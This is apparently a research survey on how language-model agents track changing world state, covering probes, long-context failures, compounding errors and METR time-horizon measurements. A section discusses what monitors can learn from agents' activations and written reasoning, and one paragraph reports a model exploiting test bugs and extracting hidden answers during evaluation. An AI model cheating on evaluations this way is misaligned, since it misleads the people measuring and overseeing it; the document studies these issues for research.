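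Part of the problem was that the models preferred the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the better action, but gave B much less when B was better, and the preference stayed with the letter when the researchers changed the labels. Putting the decoded belief into the prompt strongly influenced the choices and made them more balanced, but it didn't reliably raise payoffs, much as the table of locks didn't reliably prevent violations. Pushing the activations towards a different belief about the opponent changed the choices in the expected direction in only about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

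The beliefs that the probes decoded also responded less to evidence as the games went on. By round 10, the correlation between changes in these beliefs and the changes the evidence justified had fallen to less than half its initial value.

The prompt called for a single-letter answer, so these results show how the models play without written reasoning. Newer models do better. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated beliefs and actions largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

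Comparisons of this kind are fair only if the better choice depends only on information the agent can see. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test in which agents restock a shop's inventory for 26 simulated weeks, therefore compares the agents with a statistical program that sees the same weekly reports. The probes in the game study read only the model's own activations, but, unlike the model, they were trained on games in which the researchers knew the opponent's strategy.

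### What a monitor can learn from the state

Someone monitoring an agent might hope to catch mistakes by asking it about the state or reading the state from its activations. Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether the answer and the action use the same information. They ended the same histories with either the question about the lock or the start of a command, and patched activations from the locked version into the unlocked one.

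In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, patching the history after the opening lock reproduced up to 57 percent of the difference in the action but at most 19 percent of the difference in the answer. The answer depended mostly on activations at the words of the question, which are absent when the agent acts. A monitor that asks about the lock may therefore make the model work out something it would not otherwise have used.

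The researchers also repeated the test on 53 pairs where a toggle had changed the lock but both the answer and the action still followed the initial value. Patching the history reproduced 81 percent of the difference in the action, all of it in the wrong direction.

A probe's accuracy was also a poor guide to how much its direction affected the model's answer. At the last token of the question, one probe distinguished locked from unlocked cases almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98 to 0.99), but patching only its direction reproduced at most 2 percent of the effect on the answer. A direction based on the average difference between locked and unlocked cases was slightly less accurate but reproduced most of the effect. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in an older model, Llama-2-7B. Its probes often detected whether a step was leading to success,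 but pushing the activations in the "success" direction raised the agent's accuracy by only 1.1 percent.

The written reasoning is better to monitor, because swapping it changed what the agent did. A monitor would have to read the plan as well as the stated facts, since changing the facts alone rarely changed the command. It may also detect a choice only after the model has settled on it. Okcu and colleagues interrupted GPT-OSS-20B at many points in its reasoning to make it choose a move, and found that its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. Where the reasoning stated a choice explicitly, the preference had usually settled hundreds of tokens earlier. When they inserted partial reasoning from a different decision, the forced choice followed the inserted text, whereas editing activations gave them little control over it.

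A late warning is still useful if the monitor reads the reasoning before the command runs. Mouseli and Moayedi did not test any monitor, and their setup gave the agents no reason to hide their plans. For a rule as simple as the one about locked files, a short program can replay the history to find every lock and block the command if the file is locked, without determining whether the agent represents the file as locked.

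## Does a longer history make state tracking worse?

In the file task, Qwen3-8B without reasoning had a higher violation rate in sixteen-turn episodes than in eight-turn ones. The longer episodes had more text, more toggles and more outdated statements about locks, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

Suppose an agent has to say which port a server is using now. Each row below changes one thing about the history in the top row:

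| What changes | History | Current port |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The port is 8000. Add 10 to the port. | 8010 |
| More text | The same two lines, with 10,000 lines of unrelated test results between them | 8010 |
| More updates | The port is 8000. "Add 10 to the port" then appears twenty times. | 8200 |
| More outdated values | The same two lines, then a note that the server used ports 7000, 7500 and 9000 last year | 8010 |

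Ordinary histories mix all three. If a log sets the port to 8010, then 8020, then 8030, each line is an update that leaves an outdated value behind, but only the last line matters for the answer. The state may also grow. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) points out that accuracy may fall over many steps just because there is more to keep track of.

### More text, same facts

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave models short problems, such as adding three of 50 listed variables, with up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the facts and the question. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the facts and the question word for word. With the full 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, about as often as without the essays, but its accuracy at solving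 them still fell by 24.2 percent.

The researchers then blocked all attention to the filler, so that the model could use only the facts and the question, which were still far apart. Llama's accuracy at adding three variables fell from 97 to 47 percent. In another version, they put blank spaces before the whole problem, which kept the facts next to the question, and accuracy still fell by up to 20 percent. A longer input therefore seems to do harm in at least two ways, by separating the facts from the question and by adding tokens that can draw the model's attention.

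Larger models were much less sensitive. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the variables perfectly across 30,000 blank spaces, and GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 percentage points on any task.

A model can fail to track state even when it can find every update in the text. Researchers used to attribute failures on long texts mainly to search. The best-known finding, from 2023, was that models used information well at the start or end of a text but often got "lost in the middle", which is no longer a good general description. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that answers in a single pass. Jev answered every lookup question correctly in texts of up to 20,000 tokens, wherever the answer was, but it started to make mistakes when a question about a user's current projects depended on just two updates. With 16 updates, it was right only 53 to 80 percent of the time, although it could still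 find each update when asked about it. Of its 145 wrong answers, 134 gave an earlier state of the same user.

### Old values that compete with the current one

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of values for 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock", and asked for the latest value in each. Each new value replaced the one before, so the models had nothing to calculate. As the number of values per category rose from 3 to 400, each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Many of the wrong answers were earlier values from the same category. Telling the models to ignore old values helped only slightly.

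To rule out length as the cause, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly always right with two categories but was right less than 5 percent of the time with all 46, so length isn't the whole explanation. However, the control varies only how many answers the model must give, and the number of old values in each category stays the same.

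Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, tested this more directly by comparing texts of equal length with and without repeated assignments to the variable in question. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect without the repeated assignments and got worse as old values accumulated. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. The effect was stronger in longer texts.

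They also changed only the position of an old value, which the text explicitly described as historical. Moving the line with that value closer to the question raised Qwen's rate of answering with an old value from 14.8 to 36.7 percent. GPT-4o never gave an old value in this test.

Newer models are much better at following a single variable. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an outdated answer to 32 of 36 prompts even after brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. Following many variables at once is harder. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models streams like Wang and Sun's, and average accuracy on the latest values fell from 94 percent with 3 values per category to 3 percent with 300. The weakness is not universal. On a measure that combines all the levels and has a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170, while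 GPT-5 scored 99.

### Updates that build on each other

The text contains the answer when each value replaces the last, but the model has to compute it when updates build on each other, as in the row with twenty additions.

The number of updates matters much more for some kinds of update than for others. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which tests sequences of up to 64,000 state changes and sorts them by type of update. Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on aperiodic tasks, in which repeating an update eventually stops changing the state. For example, setting a port to 8000 twice has the same effect as setting it once. The models got much worse with length when repeated updates kept changing the state, as flipping a switch does. Their accuracy fell almost to zero on the hardest problems, which come from the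 general class that includes the five-ball problem.

Guo and colleagues found the same weakness in logs that look more like an agent's history. Each log recorded 2,048 operations, such as passing parcels around a warehouse with 16 slots, and the models had to say what one slot contained at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and ran out of space on another nine. Both models got all 40 right when the prompt listed the final contents of the slots, so they could read the state when it was given but often failed to work it out from the log.

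Opus also had trouble when operations took effect only after a later line confirmed them. It answered 12 of 17 such questions correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when the log stated each effect where it happened. Revisions that don't build on each other caused few problems. In purchasing and scheduling tasks where the requirements changed, four reasoning models each chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases.

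### Why accuracy falls

One explanation is diluted attention. Attention divides a fixed total among tokens. If the current value has the score $s_c$ and each of $k$ old values has the score $s_o$, the current value's share of the attention these values receive is

$$\frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + k\,e^{s_o}}$$

Suppose the current value receives ten times as much attention as any single old value. Its share of their combined attention falls from 91 percent with one old value to 50 percent with ten and 14 percent with 64. *Learning to Forget* (2026) gives the same explanation, that outdated entries outweigh the current one because there are so many of them.

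Guo and colleagues provide good evidence that small open models can give old values because they attend too much to them, even when the current value is still represented in the network. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value, a linear probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 85 percent. The old values' share of attention was 19.4 percentage points higher on these failures than on correct answers. The researchers then shifted attention from the old values to the current one in selected heads. This raised accuracy from 42 to 89 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5 to 81 percent in Mistral-7B, and changing random heads had less effect. A simpler version of the edit barely helped Qwen2.5-14B. The edits relied on knowing in advance which value was current, so the experiment is better evidence of a cause than of a practical remedy.

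No single line in the parcel logs states the answer, so diluted attention doesn't explain the failures there. They more likely come from limits on how many dependent updates a network can combine in one pass, or from mistakes in its written reasoning. Internal signals can also fade as updates accumulate, as Tang and colleagues found for the link between a removed object and its box.

A token's position also matters. Most of these models use rotary position encoding, which makes the attention score between a query and a key depend on the distance between them. Guo and colleagues show mathematically that the closer of two otherwise identical tokens doesn't always get the higher score. Du and colleagues' test with blocked filler is the strongest evidence that distance itself can lower accuracy.

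The evidence that models generally prefer early tokens is weaker. Chattaraj and Raj suggest such a preference because, when there were few updates, the wrong values their models gave came mostly from early in the stream. However, they did not measure attention, and in Guo and colleagues' tests the models favoured the most recent of the outdated values.

Models may also have seen too few examples that long in training. Du and colleagues link their results to an explanation from earlier work, that models are biased towards the positions common in training. This bias would also fit the chess networks that broke down in games longer than any they had trained on. The best test would be to train the same language model with and without more long examples, but none of these studies did that.

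### Agents in larger worlds

Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, lengthen an agent's history by enlarging the world around a fixed task. In one of their 15 tasks, the agent collects the details of final exams from course pages and emails and enters them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while a program adds courses, announcements and emails. The length is the number of tokens in all the data the agent would need to read. These are the percentages of tasks completed, with 75 attempts at each length:

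| Model | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 76.0 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

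The longest setting exceeded the context windows of some models, including Claude's 200,000-token window, so the agent program dropped the oldest text for those models. This can't explain the fall in Gemini's score, because Gemini's window holds about a million tokens.

Much of the decline came from agents that stopped looking for information too early. Beyond 96,000 tokens, the number of tool calls hardly rose, although there was more to read. In one run, the agent fetched the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200, found none that matched and stopped. In other runs, agents lost track of facts they had read. One agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. LOCA-bench therefore measures how well agents explore and collect information as well as keep track of it. More data also gives agents more items to get right.

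When the models could write programs that called the tools and returned only the results, GPT-5.2's score at 128,000 tokens rose from 38.7 to 49.3 percent. Keeping raw data out of the history probably helped, but programs are also better at going through every page.

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a guessing game to generate histories of 32,000 to 4 million tokens. A program tries to identify a hidden item, such as a Pokémon, and after each wrong guess is told which attributes match and whether each number is too high or too low. After the game ends, the language model reads the history and answers questions about it. The "concise" version has hundreds of rounds, with search tools that return short lists, while the "verbose" version has fewer rounds and long, unfiltered lists.

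At a million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below 40 and GPT-4.1 below 30, while Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 even at two million. The open models, which included DeepSeek-V3.2 and several versions of Qwen, averaged close to zero by a million tokens.

Total length explains only part of the difficulty. All the logs in the next table contain 128,000 tokens, but GPT-4.1's accuracy on them ranges from 25 to 68 percent. Fang and colleagues estimated how much text a model has to go through to collect the evidence for one question:

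| Log | Question about | Text needed (tokens) | GPT-4.1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
| Concise | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | Search results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | Search results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy falls as questions require more of the text, but the questions about feedback and search results also differ in other ways. The hardest question required the model to combine all the clues and name the hidden item. GPT-4.1 got roughly 30 to 40 percent of these right in the shorter Pokémon logs, but nearly every model scored close to zero when codes replaced the names and attributes, so some of the earlier success probably came from knowing Pokémon. The hidden item never changes during a game, so the benchmark tests whether a model can narrow down the possibilities, not whether it can follow a changing world.

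### What current long-context scores measure

According to *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), developers still rely mainly on tests of whether a model can find information. In OpenAI's MRCR, a model must find a particular passage among several similar ones in a long text. In OpenAI's GraphWalks, it gets a list of the links in a network and must work out which points can be reached from a given one. This requires combining facts, but the network stays the same. Questions about novels also use a fixed text. In *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 answered 74.3 percent of such questions correctly with the whole book in its prompt, and GPT-5.5 answered 56.7 percent.

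Yen and colleagues tested finding facts separately from updating them. At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found facts nearly perfectly. But they often did no better than simple baselines such as guessing when they had to follow balls under swapped cups, count coins in changing piles or keep track of orders in a market. The companies have since released stronger models.

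A common measure of long-context ability is effective context length, which *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) describes as the longest input at which a model's accuracy stays above a fixed threshold. A single figure can mislead, because a model may have a much shorter effective length for updating a fact than for finding it. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) also notes that many memory benchmarks count outdated answers the same as any other error. Their scores therefore don't show how often a model relied on an old value.

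The poor results in *LEAPS* depend partly on the rules of the test. The number of updates grew with the length of the input. The researchers told the models not to use code and gave reasoning models about 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning. For a 512,000-token input, that is one reasoning token for every 32 input tokens, far too few to write down each swap. One Qwen model was still working through the swaps when it ran out of tokens. In a separate test on shorter inputs, raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens brought little further improvement. A script could replay these swaps, so the scores matter more for histories in ordinary prose, where the updates are hard to turn into a program.

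## How do small errors in state become failures of a long task?

A model can update its account of the world correctly almost every time and still fail most long tasks. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened on earlier steps, and a single error ruins the task. The probability of completing $n$ steps is then $p^n$. At 99 percent accuracy per step, an agent completes a 10-step task 90 percent of the time, a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, and a 500-step task less than 1 percent of the time.

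Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With $s$ = 0.5, the result is about 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9 percent. A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy therefore lets a model finish tasks about ten times longer. Scores on short tasks can level off while the length of the tasks a model can finish is still growing quickly.

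The formula assumes that the risk is the same at every step, that one error doesn't affect the chance of another, and that the agent never repairs an error. The last assumption often fails. In the file task, an agent that has lost track of beta.log can correct the error by checking the file or issuing the lock command. If the agent only counts toggles, one miscount makes every later answer about that lock wrong until a second miscount cancels it.

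If an agent repairs a share $c$ of its errors before they do harm, the harmful error rate per step falls from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-c)$. An agent with 99 percent accuracy that repairs nine out of ten errors can therefore handle tasks as long as an agent with 99.9 percent accuracy that repairs none. Some errors do no harm even without repair, such as a wrong belief about a file that the agent never touches again. But checking for errors takes steps, and an agent may have no way to restore a file it has deleted.

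### When a model reads its own mistakes

Tasks can also go worse than the formula predicts if one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a running total. They gave models a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99, then sent one word per turn. The model had to add that word's number to its total and reply with the new total. It didn't need to plan or know anything that wasn't in the prompt.

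Suppose "apple" is 17, "river" is −40 and "stone" is 8. The correct running totals are 17, −23 and −15. A model that answers 17, −33 and −25 makes its only mistake in the second turn. In the third turn it adds 8 correctly, but to the wrong total. Sinha and colleagues measured the accuracy of each update separately from whether the whole sequence was right, so they could tell a new error from one carried forward.

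The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without written reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of the sequences. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have been at most 95.5 percent per turn. Since the model started out nearly perfect, it must have become less accurate as it went on. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both had started out almost perfect.

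Part of the decline in accuracy comes from the longer text. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured the accuracy of its update at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell in all the models, including the largest. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

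Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't get worse as errors accumulated, even when every earlier reply was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors didn't affect them. Reinforcement learning may also have made them less likely to continue a pattern of wrong answers. Ordinary models told to reason step by step still got worse as errors accumulated, so written reasoning alone was not enough to prevent the decline.

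Asking Gemma models to check their previous total each turn helped at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. Qwen3's reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while doing it. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, because its context then contained fewer of its own errors. Dropping the older turns is safe here because the last total contains everything the model needs from the past, which is not true of most agent tasks.

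Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that 48 percent of failures resembled it in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, 33 percent in WebShop, and 20 percent in GAIA, a set of research questions. These figures are rough because they searched for runs in which the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake, and repetition can have other causes. For example, an agent that gets the same search results each time may make the same bad choice even if its past choices don't influence it.

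In another test, the models received many words at once and could reason before giving one total. The researchers looked for the largest number of words at which a model was right at least 80 percent of the time:

| Model | Words added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one uncorrected error in 9,750 steps, and Claude's about one in 1,940. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle more than six words. These results are from 2025, and stronger models have since replaced all four. They are also weak evidence of how far an agent can get in less repetitive work, where it has to decide what to do next and each action can go wrong in many ways.

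### Gradual decline or sudden collapse?

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, argue that agents track the state reliably up to a critical point and then fail abruptly. They built three simulated environments. In StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers in a required order. In GraphNav, it finds a route through rooms whose doors depend on keys and switches. In ToolDAG, it calls software tools that need the outputs of earlier tools.

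After every action, the simulator recorded the true state and whether the action was possible. The researchers varied how many items the agent had to track and how many conditions each action depended on. At every step, the agent called its language model to plan, update a written record of the state, and check itself.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested on a grid with four values each for the number of tracked items and the number of conditions, and its success collapsed between 5 and 20 items. In a finer scan with the number of conditions held at its lowest level, the critical point was about 14 items. In GraphNav, the number of conditions mattered more. ToolDAG became too hard with fewer items and conditions than the other two.

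The state usually went wrong before the actions did. In 71 to 78 percent of failed runs, depending on the environment and model, the written record became seriously inaccurate before the first invalid action, typically two steps before. The table shows how closely Claude Haiku 4.5's record matched the true state as that action approached:

| Environment | 3 steps before | 2 steps before | 1 step before | First invalid action |
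|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatefulPuzzle | 84% | 68% | 51% | 39% |
| GraphNav | 81% | 66% | 52% | 41% |
| ToolDAG | 79% | 63% | 49% | 37% |

This is good evidence that many of these agents were basing their choices on a false record of the world. It doesn't show that a correct record would have prevented their failures, because Song and Cai didn't correct the record and rerun the failed cases. In the file task, Qwen3-8B often moved locked files even when its prompt included a correct table of the locks. The averages also exaggerate how steadily the record decays, because they include only runs that were about to fail.

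The study measures what the agent wrote down. The network's activations may have contained a better account, or the model may have found the right facts in its observations and copied them badly. The result therefore applies most directly to agents that rely on a written record. In such agents, an error can spread without self-conditioning because the model builds each new record from the last one.

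The evidence for a sudden collapse is weaker. With only four values on each side of the grid, a steady decline between two neighbouring values would look like a jump. Song and Cai also used pilot runs to choose an environment that already showed a sharp drop, so the main grid can't show how common such drops are. The finer scan narrows down where success falls, but its critical point is defined as the place where success crosses a threshold, and a gradual decline would cross one too.

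Compounding can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose an agent's accuracy per step is 99.5 percent when it tracks 5 items, 98 percent with 10, and 95 percent with 15. On a 50-step task, its success rate would fall from 78 to 36 to 8 percent, even though its accuracy per step fell by only 4.5 points. To distinguish this from a real collapse, researchers would need to plot accuracy per step against the number of items and check whether it also drops sharply.

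Song and Cai don't claim a phase transition in the full physical sense, which would require showing that the drop becomes sharper as the system grows. Their results also don't support their statement that stronger models reach the boundary later. The critical point was 18.9 items for GPT-4o mini but 15.6 for the larger GPT-4o, 14.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9.8 for Llama 3 70B. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and organising the agent differently could change these limits.

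### What measurements of task length show

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measurements of how long a task agents can finish. It gives agents a set of software, machine-learning and security tasks, estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and fits a curve relating the agents' success rates to these times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which this curve passes through 50 percent.

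A horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR excludes work that people could easily split up and do in parallel, so a running total of 2,000 numbers would not count as a long task. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Such debugging depends heavily on state, but METR's scores don't show how many failures began with a mistaken belief about that state.

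Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the risk of failure is the same in every minute of human working time. This is the compounding formula again, with minutes in place of steps. If $h$ is the 50 percent horizon, the success rate on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's 50 percent horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, which would put the 80 percent horizon at 93 minutes. METR's figure for the 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes. The model failed more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant risk would predict.

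Hamilton (2026) therefore fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, one that lets the risk change with length:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

The risk is constant when $k$ = 1 and falls over time when $k$ is below 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model. In February 2026, Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of constant risk. He puts $k$ at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people.

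*Task duration* may instead measure difficulty, much as a rating measures a chess player's strength. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* develops this idea, in which an attempt resembles a match between the agent and the task. In its simplest form, the agent wins with probability $h/(h+t)$. The next table gives the success rates that each formula implies for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of four hours:

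| Length of task | Constant risk | Falling risk, $k$ = 0.6 | Falling risk, $k$ = 0.37 | Difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 88% | 78% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 66% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% | 20% |
| 40 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% | 9% |

The difficulty rating doesn't include steps or a build-up of errors, yet for long tasks it gives nearly the same answers as falling risk with $k$ = 0.6. Hamilton also found that METR's curve, a more flexible version of the difficulty rating, fitted about as well as his. A good fit to these data therefore can't establish how agents fail.

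### Does the risk really fall during a task?

A falling risk of failure seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues, who found that models made more mistakes as they went on. One reason may be that METR's agents can run their code, read the errors and fix them, whereas models in the running-total task got no sign that an answer was wrong. The two studies also measure different things. Sinha and colleagues observed each turn of a run, while Hamilton and Ord compared success on short and long tasks, which doesn't show when during a run the agent went wrong.

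When results are averaged across tasks, an agent's risk of failing per minute can appear to fall over time even if it is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of failing each minute on half of all tasks and a 5 percent chance on the other half. It succeeds on 49 percent of one-hour tasks. If the risk were the same on every task, that one-hour rate would imply success on 24 percent of two-hour tasks. The agent instead succeeds on 44 percent, because it fails most of the hard tasks within the first hour.

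METR's data show large differences between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had an even chance of success, an agent that tried each one six times would succeed every time on only one task in 64. Differences between tasks could therefore explain much of the apparent fall in risk, although the agents may also recover from errors.

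If sudden collapse made every task impossible at about the same length, the 80 and 50 percent horizons would be close together. For Claude Opus 4.5, they differ by a factor of almost 11, compared with about 3 under constant risk. But the point of collapse could differ from task to task, depending on how many facts the agent must track, and averaging many sharp drops would produce a gradual decline. That would also fit GPT-5's results, which include many tasks that it always or never completed. METR measures task length by human working time, which is a poor measure of how much there is to track, so its data can neither confirm nor rule out the collapse that Song and Cai describe.

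The time a task takes humans isn't a consistent measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

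### How long the horizons are now

Horizons have grown quickly, but individual estimates are sensitive to the data and the curve fitted to them. In a note on its statistical choices, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours in March. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. Better results lowered the estimate because METR's curve has a fixed form. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, so it reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. The same change nearly doubled the 80 percent horizon, to over two hours.

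Cheating also makes a model's time horizon hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes exploited bugs in the tests or extracted hidden answers. Its 50 percent horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

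METR published its next major update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

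The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

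This growth rules out the kind of fixed limit on task length that the smaller models in Song and Cai's study might suggest. We can't tell from it whether the newer agents make fewer errors about the state or repair more of them. High reliability also remains largely unmeasured. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, the 99 percent horizon would be 35 minutes if the risk of failure were constant, but only about 2 minutes with $k$ = 0.6.

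## What happens when the world changes and the agent does not notice?

An agent can repair an error only if something reveals it. The file task makes this easy because a notice announces every toggle of a lock. Without the notices, even an agent that reasoned perfectly would end up with false beliefs about the locks. An agent's picture of the world can go wrong in at least four ways that have little to do with how well it combines the events in its history:

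| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| An action fails silently | A command to create a folder fails, and the agent gets no error message or overlooks it. |
| Someone else changes the world | A colleague cancels a booking after the agent has confirmed it. |
| A tool returns old data | A search still lists a hotel room that sold ten minutes ago. |
| The agent misjudges its environment | The agent treats a company's live database as a test copy. |

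A stale belief is one that was true when the agent formed it but that a later change has made false. *State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents* (2026) tested an agent on tasks that included managing resources whose availability could change without its knowledge. Keeping more of its earlier notes did not stop the agent's account from diverging from the truth. The study used only one small model, with 2 billion parameters, but the result makes sense because a longer history doesn't help if nobody reported the change.

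### How sure should the agent be?

When an agent can't see the state directly, it can keep a belief state and update it after each action. Let $b(s)$ be the probability of state $s$ before the agent takes action $a$. Let $T(s' \mid s, a)$ be the probability that the world then moves from $s$ to $s'$, including anything other people do in the meantime. Let $O(o \mid s', a)$ be the probability of seeing observation $o$ if the new state is $s'$. The updated belief is

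$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'', a)\,\sum_s T(s'' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}$$

The sum over $s$ predicts the new state, $O$ adjusts the prediction to fit the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an agent sends a request to book a train seat, and the request times out. Such requests succeed 90 percent of the time. A timeout follows 5 percent of successes, when the reply gets lost, and 60 percent of failures. The probability that the booking exists is

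$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.045}{0.105} \approx 0.43$$

If 45 of every 1,000 booking requests succeed but time out, and 60 fail and time out, then a request that times out has a 43 percent chance of having succeeded. If the agent sends it again without checking, and the second request has a 90 percent chance of succeeding, there is a 39 percent chance that the agent ends up with two bookings (0.43 × 0.9). If it moves on, there is a 57 percent chance that it has none. The agent should look up its bookings before doing either.

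The lookup may return old data. Suppose the list omits a new booking 20 percent of the time. If it shows no booking, there is still a 13 percent chance that the booking exists. If a second ticket would be expensive, the agent should wait and look again.

An agent should also become less sure of its beliefs when it observes nothing. If there is a 1 percent chance each hour that someone cancels a confirmed booking, the agent should be only 79 percent sure that the booking still stands after a day without news.

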